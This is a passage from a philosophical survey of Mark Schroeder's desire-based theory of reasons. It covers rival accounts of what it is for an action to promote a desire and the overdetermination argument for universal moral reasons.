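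Schroeder has a different argument against basing reasons on value. He thinks a value-based theory must explain cases like that of Larry and his daughter by appealing to value that is relative to particular people, so that Anne's welfare has a value relative to Larry that it doesn't have relative to a stranger. He has argued elsewhere that there is no such value. The best sense he can make of it is in terms of what a person has reason to prefer, and a general account of reasons can't rely on that because it must also explain reasons to prefer things.

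### From Ronnie's reason to every reason

The argument from Eve and Japheth supports only treating Ronnie's case as a promising place to look for an explanation. The comparison with triangles supports a more ambitious argument from his case. Ronnie's psychology helps explain his reason, and according to Schroeder, the Standard Model can't account for how. He conjectures that the only alternative is that Ronnie's kind of psychological state is part of what it is to have a reason. If so, nobody could have a reason without being in such a state, just as nothing could be a triangle without having three sides. Everyone who has a reason to help Katie would then have to be in some psychological state that helps explain that reason.

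The conjecture may be false, because desires may explain reasons in some third way. The argument also assumes that Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason not to murder are reasons in the same sense. Schroeder would find it very surprising if the word "reason" were ambiguous. Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality depends on general principles, also doubts that we need an informative general theory of reasons. Schroeder concedes he can say little to convince Dancy, but he thinks the argument from supervenience supports having such a theory.

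Schroeder also argues for starting from Ronnie's case by comparing it with the alternatives. If we started from Al's promise, we could explain everyone's reason to help Katie only if everyone had actually promised to help her, because Al's reason comes from a promise he made, not one he might have made. If we started from Larry's reason, everyone would have to be Katie's father. If we can extend Ronnie's case to Katie's, that favours starting from Ronnie's, but critics who press the too-few-reasons objection deny that we can.

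### Enjoyment instead of desire

A critic can also deny that Ronnie's desire gives him his reason. Heathwood discusses choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when you want chocolate. He argues that your reason to choose chocolate is that you will enjoy it more. People want what they expect to enjoy, so a desire is a reliable sign of a reason, but it doesn't provide one. It seems natural to justify the choice by saying that you wanted chocolate, but Heathwood suspects that accepting that some reasons come from desires makes the idea that all of them do attractive.

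On this account, Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he would enjoy the dancing, and Bradley has no such reason because he wouldn't. The explanation can follow the Standard Model. Everyone has a reason to do what she would enjoy, because enjoyment is good, and going to the party is a way for Ronnie to do something he would enjoy. If so, a critic can name the shared reason that Schroeder couldn't find, at least in matters of taste. Ronnie's reason would then derive from a universal one, as Al's does, and his case would be no better a guide to reasons in general than Al's. Enjoyment less clearly explains Brett's reasons, since he may want a PhD more than he expects to enjoy having it.

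Humeans can object that enjoyment itself involves desire. The sound of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others, although they may hear the same thing. Heathwood concludes that an experience is enjoyable because the person wants to be having it while she has it. The critic may then seem to have explained Ronnie's reason by a desire after all.

Heathwood gives two replies. First, Ronnie will have this desire while he is dancing, whereas desire-based theories appeal to his present desires. Second, the desire is only one component of the enjoyment. Knowledge involves truth, but someone who thinks we have reason to seek knowledge needn't think we have reason to make things true. Similarly, enjoyment may give us reasons even though the desire within it doesn't.

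Sobel would reject the restriction to present desires, because his defence of subjectivism against Parfit relies on future dislikes. Heathwood defends it by arguing that the usual arguments for desire-based theories, including the one from motivation, support only present desires. He acknowledges that this argument doesn't apply to anyone who rejects those arguments. Schroeder rejects the argument from motivation, but his definition refers to desires that a person has, so he and Heathwood still disagree about Ronnie.

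Heathwood and Schroeder disagree about cases in which someone desires what he won't enjoy. In an example that Heathwood takes from Richard Brandt, a six-year-old wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he no longer wants this at fifty, the ride will do him no good, so Heathwood thinks his present desire gives him no reason to arrange it. According to Schroeder's definition, the boy has a reason now to do whatever would make the ride more likely, though Schroeder can say that it has very little weight. Heathwood's verdict seems more natural. But Schroeder's view would fare better with someone who works for the survival of a language that she doesn't speak or enjoy hearing. A value-based theorist would have to show that the language's survival is good in some other way, or deny that she has a reason.

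Heathwood also argues that desires are too arbitrary to be the ultimate source of reasons. If a desire is the ultimate source of a reason, there is no reason to have that desire, and he doubts that a state we have no reason to be in could justify anything. Enjoyment avoids the problem because it is a good state to be in, even if the taste that makes it possible is arbitrary. A Humean could reply that this objection relies on the Standard Model's assumption that a desire can explain a reason only with the help of a further reason. If having a reason consists partly in having a desire, the desire can help explain the reason without a further reason, just as a triangle's three sides help explain why it is a triangle without a further shape.

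The two accounts of Ronnie's reason also leave different things to explain. On the Standard Model, people share their basic reasons, and its defenders have to explain why Ronnie's reasons differ from Bradley's. On Schroeder's view, each person's reasons come from her own desires, and Katie's need is a reason for everyone only because these separate reasons overlap. He accepts that such a wide overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence and that a Humean has to explain it.

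## When an action promotes a desire

How widely people's reasons overlap depends on what it takes for an action to promote a desire. On Schroeder's definition, Katie's need is a reason for someone to help her only if it helps explain why helping would promote something that person wants. If an action promotes a desire only when it guarantees that the desire is satisfied, helping Katie promotes few desires. If making satisfaction slightly more likely is enough, helping her may promote many. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, note that the easier it is to promote a desire, the more reasons we have. Critics of the Humean theory also need an account of promotion, since they usually accept that people have some reasons to take the means to what they want.

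### Three routes home

The strictest view Schroeder considers is that a desire gives a person a reason only to do the very thing she desires to do. This fails for Ronnie, whose desire to dance gives him a reason to go to the party. A more popular view is that an action promotes a desire only if it is necessary for getting what the person wants. Schroeder thinks people find this attractive because, like Kant, they are thinking about what someone must do to achieve an end, not what she has some reason to do.

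He tests the view with the example of a drive home from work. You want to be home by six and can take any of three routes. Timely will certainly get you there in time, but its streets are ugly. Compromise is prettier and gives you an even chance of arriving by six. Scenic is exactly as pretty as Compromise but will certainly get you home late. To be home by six you must take either Timely or Compromise, but neither route is necessary on its own. So if only necessary means promote a desire, you have a reason to take one or the other, but no reason to take Timely and no reason to take Compromise. That is hard to believe, especially about Timely, which is certain to get you home by six.

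You also seem to have some reason to take Compromise, although Timely serves the same desire better. Suppose you would like a pleasant drive as well. Compromise may then be the best choice overall, but Scenic can't be, because it is no prettier and gives you no chance of being home by six. Schroeder then lowers the chance on Compromise to a third, a quarter and finally one per cent. At one per cent, you would have to care a great deal about scenery to choose Compromise over Timely, but Compromise would still be better than Scenic. He concludes that even a one per cent chance gives you some reason to take Compromise.

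The example refutes the necessary-means view, but it does not by itself show that you have a reason to take Compromise, the one per cent route. Compromise is clearly better than Scenic, but perhaps you have only a reason to take Compromise rather than Scenic, or only a reason against each, with the reason against Scenic slightly stronger. To decide whether anything counts in favour of Compromise itself, we need to know what to compare its one per cent chance with.

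### More likely than what?

Most accounts of promotion share a general formula. Where p is what the person desires and A is an action,

A promotes p if and only if Pr(p | A) > b.

Pr(p | A) is the probability of p given that she does A, and b is the baseline probability. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, treats these probabilities as objective chances or as the degrees of belief of a highly idealized thinker. Deciding how to set the baseline is harder than interpreting the probabilities.

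Schroeder's baseline is the probability of p if the person does nothing. This gives the right result in many everyday cases. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes your desire to stay dry, but opening one under a canopy doesn't, because you would stay dry there anyway. The baseline also gives the result Schroeder wants about Compromise, if doing nothing means pulling over and staying there. You would then have no chance of being home by six, so a one per cent chance is an increase.

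Evers raised two problems for this baseline. First, it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing. It could mean sitting still, doing anything other than A, or carrying on with what one was already doing. If the driver is already on Timely, carrying on will get him home by six, and turning off onto Compromise makes that less likely. Second, if doing nothing means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. Likewise, if it means carrying on, nobody could ever have a reason to carry on, though people sometimes do.

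Behrends and DiPaolo developed the second problem into a counterexample. Austin wants something to happen, and a man called Black has arranged that it will happen if Austin does nothing and not otherwise. Austin plainly has a reason to do nothing, but on Schroeder's baseline he can't have one. Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline. An action promotes a desire only if it does better than the baseline, so an action that merely matches it never counts, however good it is.

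Finlay proposed instead that the baseline is the probability of p if the person doesn't do A. Austin's case is then no problem, because if he did anything else he wouldn't get what he wants. But Behrends and DiPaolo give another case, which most later writers discuss. Debbie has three buttons. Buttons A and B are each certain to get her what she wants, and button C is certain not to. She pushes button A, and if she hadn't, she would have pushed button B. The probability that she gets what she wants is therefore 1 whether or not she pushes button A. On Finlay's proposal, pushing it doesn't promote her desire, even though it brings about what she wants.

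One could accept this result, since Debbie would have lost nothing by not pushing A. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that she has more reason to push A than to push C, and that she can't have more reason to push A without having some reason to push it. They infer a reason for one action from a comparison, as in the argument about Compromise, so someone who doubts the inference there should doubt it here.

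### The chance beforehand

It may seem more natural to compare the probability of p after an action with its probability just before. Eden Lin defends a version of this view, on which an action promotes a desire by making its object more likely than it already was. Lin's verdict on Debbie depends on whether there was some chance that she would push C. If there was, pushing A made her success more likely and so promoted her desire. If not, her success was already certain, and Lin accepts that pushing A did not promote her desire.

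Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper on whether artificial agents with very different goals would share dangerous reasons, gives a clear example of what is wrong with this baseline. Artie wants tenure and can publish regularly, sporadically or never. He is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly:

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does | Product |
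|---|---|---|---|
| Regular publication | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
| Sporadic publication | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| No publication | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Before Artie adopts any plan, his probability of getting tenure is the sum of the products, or about 0.911. It rises to 0.95 if he starts publishing regularly and falls to 0.75 if he starts publishing sporadically. On this baseline, publishing sporadically works against his desire for tenure, even though publishing nothing would give him a probability of only 0.001. Publishing regularly would be better, but that doesn't mean publishing sporadically harms his prospects.

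The result also depends, oddly, on Artie's character. If he were lazy, and the probabilities of regular publication and no publication were swapped, his prior chance of tenure would be only about 0.095, so sporadic publication would promote his desire. The lazy Artie would then have a reason to publish sporadically that the conscientious Artie lacks, although they want the same thing and each plan would work equally well for both.

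Sharadin adapted the example from a marathon-training case in Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. Lin accepts results of this kind. Elson suggests softening them by saying that Artie has a reason against publishing sporadically and a much stronger reason against publishing nothing, which puts the three plans in the right order. But Elson thinks this doesn't save the view, because a person's reasons still change with how likely she is to act on them. Suppose Debbie can push only A or C. If she is almost certain to push A, she has a reason to push it. If she is completely certain to push A, she has no reason to, so we can't say that she was certain to push it because she had a reason to.

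### Comparing one action with another

Sharadin and Dellsén respond by giving up the search for a single baseline. They hold that an action promotes a desire only in comparison with some other action. On the probabilistic version of this view, doing A rather than B promotes p if and only if Pr(p | A) > Pr(p | B). Justin Snedegar had already argued that reasons themselves depend on comparisons. In his example from *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (2013), a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake.

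The view gives the right result in all the cases so far. Pushing A rather than C promotes Debbie's desire, but pushing A rather than B doesn't, because A and B both work. Doing nothing rather than anything else promotes Austin's desire. Publishing sporadically rather than not at all promotes Artie's desire for tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't. The driver has a reason to take Compromise rather than Scenic but no reason to take it rather than Timely, which is all that Schroeder's example clearly supports.

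A drawback is that we can't say whether pushing A promotes Debbie's desire without saying what we are comparing it with. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that when people leave the comparison out, it is understood from the conversation, and is usually with not performing the action. That explains why Finlay's baseline seemed plausible. They accept that pushing A rather than not pushing it still doesn't promote Debbie's desire, since in her case not pushing A amounts to pushing B. Elson finds the appeal to context unsatisfying, since it seems clear without any context that Debbie promotes her desire. He also points out that the main argument for making promotion comparative is that every fixed baseline has failed, so a successful one would remove the main reason to hold the view.

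### Beating the worst option

Elson looks for a baseline that doesn't depend on what the person is likely to do. He rejects one candidate, the average probability of p across all the actions open to her. In his example, Rhys can buy any number of the 500 tickets in a raffle for a bicycle. Buying ten gives him a one in fifty chance of winning, which is far below the average, but it surely promotes his desire to win. The average also depends on how we count actions. Whether giving a friend £20 for lottery tickets promotes her winning shouldn't depend on whether the £1 you could give her instead is one coin or several smaller ones.

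He therefore sets the baseline as low as he can. According to Minimal Probabilism, doing A promotes p if and only if the person can do something else, B, such that Pr(p | A) > Pr(p | B). An action therefore promotes a desire unless it is the worst, or joint worst, of those available. Pushing A promotes Debbie's desire because she could have pushed C, even if she was certain not to. If C were in a locked glass case and she could only push A or B, neither would promote her desire, because she would get what she wanted either way. Sporadic publication promotes Artie's desire because he could have published nothing, and Compromise promotes the driver's because he could have taken Scenic.

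Reasons become very cheap on this view. Elson imagines having $10,000 and wanting to have $20,000 in ten years. His five options, with the probability that each will get him there, are:

- investing all the money, 0.7
- putting it in a savings account, 0.3
- doing nothing with it, 0.1
- giving half of it to charity, 0.05
- giving all of it to charity, 0.01

Minimal Probabilism implies that his desire to double his money gives him a reason to give half of it away, even though doing so halves his chance of success compared with doing nothing.

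Elson defends this with an argument like Schroeder's. Suppose the agent also wants very strongly to have his name on his old college's list of donors, and any donation would put it there. He should then give half rather than all, and his desire to double his money favours giving half. In the original case we don't mention this reason, because he ought to invest the money, and talking about reasons to do anything else would be misleading.

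One can reply that the desire merely counts more strongly against giving everything than against giving half. Elson accepts that this is the more attractive description, but he thinks we can't keep it, because the baselines that would support it, such as doing nothing, face the counterexamples above. On his own account, there are reasons both for and against every option between the best and the worst. His example shows that the desire matters to the choice between giving half and giving all, but not that it favours giving half in other comparisons.

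Behrends and DiPaolo have another case that none of these repairs accommodates. Julie pushes a button that is certain to get her what she wants. Unknown to her, Black would have made sure that she got it if she hadn't pushed the button. They think Julie promotes her desire, since Black does nothing and her own action brings about what she wants. In a later paper they conclude that an action can promote a desire even when the person is already certain to get what she wants. Elson disagrees. If Smith will die of old age before the end of the century, Elson thinks shooting him today causes his death this century but doesn't promote it. Sharadin and Dellsén's view also implies that Julie's pushing the button rather than not pushing it promotes nothing. This seems acceptable, because she had nothing to gain from pushing it.

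### Getting closer to an impossible goal

On other accounts, promotion depends on how closely the world matches what a person wants, which Sharadin and Dellsén call fit. An ascetic might desire that none of her desires be satisfied. She can't get what she wants, because if that desire were satisfied, one of her desires would be. The probability is zero whatever she does, so she can't promote the desire on any probabilistic account. Yet if someone offers her a pill that will frustrate half her desires, she seems to have a reason to take it, apparently because it would bring the world closer to what she wants.

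In earlier work, Sharadin held that an action could promote a desire by increasing either fit or probability. Sharadin and Dellsén reject this combined view. Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. If she trades them for one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery with a prize of 100 bars, her chance of getting exactly what she wants rises from zero to one per cent. On the combined view the trade promotes her desire, but it is plainly a bad trade. If she instead has 49 of the tickets and no chocolate, trading them all for one bar increases fit, so that trade also promotes her desire on the combined view.

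Their replacement is expected fit. Each possible outcome o gets a number F from 0, if it completely frustrates the desire, to 1, if it completely satisfies it. The expected fit of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EF(A, p) = Σ Pr(o | A) × F(o, p).

Doing A rather than B promotes p if and only if A has the greater expected fit. Trading 49 bars for the ticket has an expected fit of 0.01, so Annie should refuse unless 49 bars are less than a hundredth as good a match for her desire as 100. Keeping 49 tickets has an expected fit of 0.49, so she should also refuse to trade them for one bar, unless one bar is nearly half as good a match as 100.

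Elson doubts that impossible desires give people reasons. An ascetic who wants none of her desires satisfied would normally also want as few of them satisfied as possible. She can promote this second desire, and it explains why she should take the pill that frustrates half her desires. To test the idea, Elson looks for a case without such a second desire. The world is running out of fuel, and someone in Montreal wants to drive to the Pacific coast to watch the sun set over the ocean. She has enough fuel to reach Saskatchewan and is certain to find no more. If closeness is just similarity, driving there would bring the world closer to what she wants, but it would be pointless. A defender of fit could say that getting to Saskatchewan is no closer to seeing the sunset in the relevant sense. The defender would then have to explain why frustrating half the ascetic's desires does bring her closer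 to her goal.

### One action and every possible desire

A Humean who wants everyone to have a reason to help Katie has to show that helping her could promote whatever a person might want. This would be hopeless if only necessary means promoted desires. Finlay's baseline also makes it hard, because helping Katie would have to make each desired thing more likely than not helping her would. Evers points out that most things people want, such as ice cream or a visit to their parents, have so little to do with Katie that helping her won't make them more likely than doing something else would.

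Lin's baseline makes it even harder to show that everyone has a reason to help Katie. If a kind neighbour is certain to help her, doing so can't make anything more likely than it already is, so the neighbour would have no reason to help. Everyone could then have the reason only if nobody were certain to act on it.

Schroeder's baseline makes it easier to show that an action promotes a desire, since the action only has to make the desire more likely to be satisfied than doing nothing would. He hopes that acting morally raises the chance of satisfying nearly any desire at least as much as the one per cent route does for getting home by six. But a man who only wants to sit still does best by doing nothing, so helping Katie doesn't promote his desire.

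If promotion is comparative, whether an action promotes a desire depends on what the action is compared with. Almost whatever a person wants, she is more likely to get it if she helps Katie than if she walks into heavy traffic, so nearly everyone has a reason to help Katie rather than walk into traffic. But morality seems to require a reason to help Katie rather than carry on shopping, and it is much less likely that helping does better than shopping for every desire a person might have. Snedegar's account is stricter. As Elson reports it, a reason for an action must explain why the action promotes an objective better than all the alternatives under consideration. Measuring promotion by expected fit instead of probability would add reasons to pursue impossible goals, but the two measures have the same results where a person either gets what she wants or doesn't.

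Minimal Probabilism makes it easiest for an action to promote a desire, since the action only has to serve the desire better than some alternative would. Helping Katie promotes a desire for ice cream because the person helping could have thrown her own wallet into a river instead. The same is true of almost any other desire whose prospects she can affect. The exceptions include the desire that nobody help Katie, since no alternative would serve it worse than helping her. By the same definition, torturing a child promotes most desires, since some alternative would usually serve them worse.

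It is also doubtful that Katie's need would be the reason. Schroeder's definition requires a reason to help explain why the action promotes the desire. Helping Katie is better for getting ice cream than throwing away one's wallet because it leaves one with some money, and this would be true even if she didn't need help.

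## Deriving reasons for everyone from any desire at all

Schroeder's main answer to the too-few-reasons objection is that some facts are reasons for everyone because almost any desire is enough to make them reasons. In his model case, the lounge has coffee, and this fact gives Susan a reason to go there, both because she wants coffee and because she wants to talk philosophy. Schroeder says the fact is a reason for her "twice over" and calls such a reason overdetermined.

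Susan would lose this reason if she no longer wanted either. As Evers points out, people who want neither have no reason to go to the lounge, and few philosophers would be satisfied if moral reasons depended on a short list of desires like this. But other desires could give people the same reason. One colleague might want to borrow money from a philosopher, and another might be collecting signatures. The more desires on the list, the harder it is to lack them all. If every possible desire were on it, nobody who wanted anything could lack the reason. The overdetermination hypothesis is that some reasons can be explained by any desire at all in this way.

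### The argument

Set out in steps, Schroeder's argument is:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote one of her desires.
2. The desire is a background condition and not part of the reason, so different desires can make the same fact a reason for the same action.
3. Some facts help explain why an action would promote any desire that anyone could have.
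4. Every agent has at least one desire.
5. So these facts are reasons for every agent, whatever she desires.
6. They include the facts that we ordinarily count as moral reasons, such as Katie's need.

The third step is the overdetermination hypothesis. Schroeder defends the fourth step by saying that only agents have reasons, and that a being with no desires is not plausibly an agent.

If the first four steps are true, the resulting reasons depend on the agent having some desire, but not on any particular one. If she loses any one of her desires but is still an agent, she must want something else, and by the third step that desire supports the reason just as well.

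A Humean could also try to find one desire that every agent must have, an approach Schroeder associates with David Velleman. Schroeder objects that the reasons this desire supports, though everyone would have them, would still depend on the desire. He also objects that showing that every agent must have a particular desire requires strong assumptions about agency. The overdetermination hypothesis does not require agents to share any desire.

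### What the argument proves

If a lamp granted a wish to anyone who rubbed it, that fact would help explain why rubbing it would promote getting a coffee, finishing a PhD or seeing Katie recover. The fact would therefore be a reason for almost everyone to rub the lamp, and hardly anyone could lose that reason by ceasing to want some particular thing. One exception would be a person who wanted only that nobody ever rub the lamp.

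A fact could serve every possible desire in this way without contradiction. So the Humean theory is consistent with universal reasons, which most of its critics and many of its defenders had not granted. Schroeder claims only this much for the first stage of his argument, and he describes the whole book as a "possibility proof" that the Humean theory is defensible.

The proof doesn't show that there are any universal reasons, let alone moral ones. For everyone to have a reason to help Katie, helping her would have to promote any desire at all, as rubbing the lamp does. Schroeder says the hypothesis needs much more defence, especially to show that it holds for the actions we think are right and gives the right results about them. He hopes his weak account of promotion can supply that defence.

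### Mary's shoes and Gregory's commute

In chapter 6 of *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder illustrates the hypothesis with a reason for belief. Mary wants a new pair of shoes. If she is wrong about any proposition, however remote from shoes, she may be wrong about something else as a result, and that error may lead to others, until one of them makes it harder for her to get the shoes. Her desire for shoes therefore explains why she has a reason to believe any given proposition only if it is true. The same explanation could start from any other desire, so everyone would have this reason.

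Evers thinks that even this case fails. He supposes that believing a true but very abstract proposition in metaphysics is as likely to affect Mary's shopping as not believing it is to leave her shopping unaffected, and infers that believing it doesn't improve her chances of getting the shoes. But the relevant probabilities are her chances of getting the shoes if she believes the proposition and if she doesn't, and these could differ even if Evers's two probabilities are equal. Also, Schroeder claimed that Mary has a reason not to believe the proposition falsely, and she can comply with that reason by having no opinion about it.

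Evers makes a better point, which is that Schroeder's story must show that the action makes the desire more likely to be satisfied in the actual world. It isn't enough that there are countless possible situations in which an error about metaphysics keeps Mary from getting her shoes, or in which helping Katie gets someone an ice cream. Schroeder explains how an error might spread, but not why it would be more likely to spoil Mary's shopping than to help it.

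Gregory offers a moral example on Schroeder's behalf. He wants to get to work comfortably today, and it may rain. Each friend who might offer him a lift makes a comfortable trip more likely, so he has a reason to make friends with anyone who might be driving in Reading. Murderers find it harder to make friends, so he has a reason not to murder anyone. Since it seems that a similar story can be told for any desire, everyone has a reason not to murder.

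The last step needs an addition to Schroeder's account of promotion, because not murdering anyone may amount to doing nothing, which on his baseline never promotes a desire. The addition is that a desire gives a person a reason against an action if the action makes the desire's object less likely. This is a natural addition, and without it the theory would have trouble with moral prohibitions in general. Gregory argues that explanations like this one also produce absurd reasons.

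### Desires that give the argument no hold

According to the strict overdetermination hypothesis, helping Katie promotes every possible desire. We can test this against Schroeder's baseline, on which helping her promotes a desire only if it makes that desire more likely to be satisfied than doing nothing would.

Suppose a man wants Katie to suffer. Helping her makes her suffering less likely than doing nothing would, so this desire gives him no reason to help. Helping her might still lead to more suffering in a roundabout way, for example if she recovered, took up climbing and fell. But unless such accidents are more likely than her suffering would be if he left her alone, his desire counts against helping her.

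Other desires are already satisfied. A woman wants her brother to have survived a shipwreck last week, and he did survive, though she hasn't heard. The chance that he survived is already 1, so nothing she does now can raise it, and this desire gives her no reason to help Katie or do anything else. Many desires that seem already satisfied are different. Someone who owns a house usually wants to keep it, and she may be able to make that more likely.

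A third kind of desire can be satisfied by a single act. Bedke imagined Ronnie on the dance floor with nothing left to do but dance. Suppose he wants to dance to the song that is now playing. He will certainly miss his chance if he goes off to help Katie. He will also miss it if he does nothing, assuming that means standing still, so helping her doesn't make him any more likely to dance to the song. Mary's story left time for one error to lead to another, but when a desire can be satisfied only by one act now, there is no time for helping Katie to have useful effects.

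These examples refute the claim that every possible desire supports a reason to help Katie. But Schroeder claims this only of "virtually any" desire, and exceptions don't undermine his view if everyone who has one of these desires also has others that do support such a reason. The man who wants Katie to suffer presumably also has ordinary desires, such as wanting dinner. But an agent who wanted nothing except her suffering would have no reason to help her, so the hypothesis would be false of at least one possible agent.

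### Reasons to do anything whatever

A looser account of promotion might remove the exceptions. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, finds such an account in Schroeder's book, where Schroeder suggests that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that has some chance of getting you there. By this standard, even the man who wants Katie to suffer has a reason to help her, since there is some chance that she will take up climbing.

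McPherson objects that everyone would then have a reason to do everything, a result he calls explosion. There is some chance that you will get home on time if you scratch your ear, run the other way or try to drive off a cliff. If chances are degrees of belief, we should arguably never give any possibility zero chance. If they are objective, there is always a minute chance of a quantum miracle.

He argues that Mary's story leads to the same result. Suppose he is looking for his keys, which are in the kitchen, and wrongly believes that Amy has them. If he also wrongly believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find them, but if he knows that she is far away, he won't. So a second false belief can make up for the first. If the possibility that a false belief will cost Mary her shoes gives her a reason to believe a proposition only if it is true, then the possibility that a false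 belief will get her the shoes gives her a reason to believe it only if it is false.

McPherson doubts that Schroeder's definition avoids explosion by also requiring the reason to help explain why the action promotes the desire. He conjectures that if Katie's need helps explain why helping her promotes any agent's desires, it will also help explain why harming her does. The conjecture is plausible even without the looser account. If Katie is lying injured in the street, her condition helps explain why robbing her would be easy, and so why it would make the robber more likely to get an ice cream.

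McPherson concludes that Schroeder needs accounts of promotion and explanation that favour some actions over others and yet apply to agents whose desires differ as widely as possible. There must also be independent reason to think these accounts are correct, and the resulting universal reasons must roughly match those of ordinary morality. He thinks this last requirement is the most hopeless, because neither account mentions the content of any action. It would be remarkable if loosening a relation defined without regard to content gave everyone reasons to be kind and honest in particular.

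A further objection is that if reasons are so easy to come by, going to the party would surely promote some aim of Bradley's, partly because there will be dancing. The dancing would then be a reason for him to go, as it is for Ronnie, and the contrast the theory was meant to explain would disappear. Schroeder could say that Bradley's reason is so slight that we overlook it. But he asked us to begin with our judgment that Bradley has no such reason, so he can't explain away every judgment of this kind.

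In his reply, Schroeder rejects McPherson's account of how lax his own notion of promotion is, though he admits that the book suggests it. He agrees that the notion must be weak enough to yield moral reasons but not so weak that it yields reasons for everything, and he compares this to walking a tightrope. He says he doesn't know whether it can be done, and that to find out he would have to work out explanations of particular moral reasons, which he had hoped to avoid.

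### Some desire that every moral agent has

The strict hypothesis is stronger than a Humean needs. Schroeder credits Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Three problems for Schroeder's hypotheticalism*, with distinguishing the claim that any desire would explain a given moral reason from the claim that every agent has some desire that explains it. Schroeder now prefers the second, weaker claim. It allows for the man who wants Katie to suffer, provided he also has a suitable desire. But it means that Schroeder, like Velleman, has to make an ambitious claim about what agents must want. He admits that he had exaggerated the difference between his view and Velleman's.

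Schroeder makes the task easier by reducing the number of people who must share the reason. Small children and some animals seem to act for reasons but can't appreciate moral ones, so there is some doubt that moral reasons apply to them. He therefore suggests that moral reasons need only be reasons for every moral agent. We may be able to say more about what the members of this narrower class want.

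Schroeder sketches one explanation, without committing himself to it. If an action is morally required, other people have reasons to expect it of us and to censure us if we don't do it. Suppose we could explain why all moral agents have a reason to expect this of one another. Anyone who wants esteem, love or approval, or just not to be despised, would then have a reason to live up to these expectations. If moral agency is a social kind of agency, perhaps all moral agents want something like this. He doubts that this could fully explain why we should act morally, and suspects that several overlapping explanations are needed.

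The sketch doesn't yet explain why moral agents have reasons to expect particular things of one another, and the appeal to the desire for esteem depends on this. Liz poses a more serious difficulty. She doesn't care about approval, and if she also doesn't mind being unloved or despised, she has none of the desires the explanation requires. Schroeder would have to find her another suitable desire or say that she isn't a moral agent. Denying that she is a moral agent would put her in the same position as a small child, although she understands perfectly well what people expect of her and appals us because she refuses to care.

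Schroeder's book offers two other, weaker accounts of universal reasons. They might be the reasons that all possible human beings share, which a diabolical but intelligent Martian could lack, or the reasons shared by the people around here. McPherson thinks the restriction to humans barely helps, because human desires also vary a great deal. He says that a Humean who accepts the local version might as well relate reasons to each person separately. Schroeder replies that there is a good reason not to go that far. If "there is a reason" always refers to a group that includes the speaker and is fixed by the conversation, then "if something is wrong, there is a reason not to do it" can be true in every conversation.

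*Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* argues that the theory cannot make moral reasons universal enough and should aim for something more modest. It adds that even if adjusting the theory made morality roughly universal, morality might still lack other features we want a moral system to have. Schroeder's later position accepts that the theory's aims must be more modest. Whether that position succeeds depends on whether the objection was partly about people like Liz, which it plainly was.

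### Knowing that everyone has a reason

Schroeder also has to explain how people know about universal reasons, if there are any. On his account, part of having a desire is that certain facts strike you as reasons. Because Susan wants coffee, the fact that there is coffee in the lounge strikes her as a reason to go there. The same desire helps make that fact a reason, so it is no accident that the appearance is correct. Schroeder compares this with perception.

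McPherson objects that this explains only how people know their own reasons. Susan's desires don't make anything strike her as a reason for someone else. This seems right for matters of taste, since I need some idea of what you like before I can say that you have a reason to order the bok choy. But I can see that you have a reason to help Katie as directly as I see that I do, without considering what you want. With memory, by contrast, I can usually tell at once what I remember but have to work out what you remember.

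The problem is worse when we claim to know that a reason is universal, since we must then know that people we have never met have it. If the overdetermination hypothesis is true, we can infer that they have a reason to help Katie without knowing what they want. But we would first have to know that helping her promotes whatever anyone wants, and people don't work that out before they become convinced that everyone should help her.

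Schroeder concedes that he treats the two kinds of judgment differently, and that this has bothered him for some time. He suggests that we judge other people's reasons by imagining ourselves in their position, or by applying general beliefs. Another possibility, based on his idea about expectations, is that when an action is wrong, we directly recognize our own reason to expect others not to do it, and infer that they have a reason not to. This would explain why the judgment doesn't begin with their desires. But the inference is reliable only if they care about other people's expectations, so it fails with Liz.

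### Coffee and torture

If the overdetermination hypothesis is true, my desire for coffee explains why a child's pain is a reason for me not to torture her. Even if the theory gives everyone the right reasons, this seems a bizarre explanation of them, because what is wrong with torturing a child has nothing to do with coffee.

Schroeder's first defence against objections of this kind is that my reason is the child's pain, and the desire is only a background condition. Sobel, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks this misses the point of what Schroeder calls the Wrong Place Objection. People who think desires are the wrong place to look for the source of our reasons are unlikely to object less if the desire only explains why something is a reason.

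The overdetermination hypothesis suggests a better defence. I would have the same reason not to torture children if I wanted tea or a quiet life instead of coffee. The objection would be strong if the reason depended on wanting coffee, because a person who stopped wanting it would then have no reason not to torture children. But torturing children gets in the way of whatever a person wants, and this general fact sounds less absurd as an explanation of the reason than the desire for coffee does.

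Each of these explanations is still about how torture frustrates the torturer's aims. Having many of them doesn't make any of them the right one, just as having twenty selfish motives for visiting his mother doesn't mean a man visits her out of love. In Gregory's story the murderer loses lifts to work, and the victim's death matters only because it leads to this. The death counts as a reason on Schroeder's definition, since it is part of why the murderer loses friends. But on that definition a child's pain would also be the reason not to torture the child if a god punished torturers by frustrating all their desires, and that was an example of a reason with the wrong explanation.

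Overdetermination also fails the strict version of the condition of right explanation, since each explanation still appeals to a desire for something in particular. Evers also objects that if nothing settles what counts as doing nothing, a person may have a reason to stop torturing a cat when we compare stopping with one alternative but not with another. It would then be neither true nor false without qualification that he has a reason to stop.

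### The five conditions

The table compares Schroeder's original hypothesis with his revised proposal about moral agents and the view that all agents share one desire.

| Condition | Any desire will do | Every moral agent has some suitable social desire | All agents share one desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Met for people with suitable desires | Met for people who want esteem, love or approval | Met if morality serves the shared desire |
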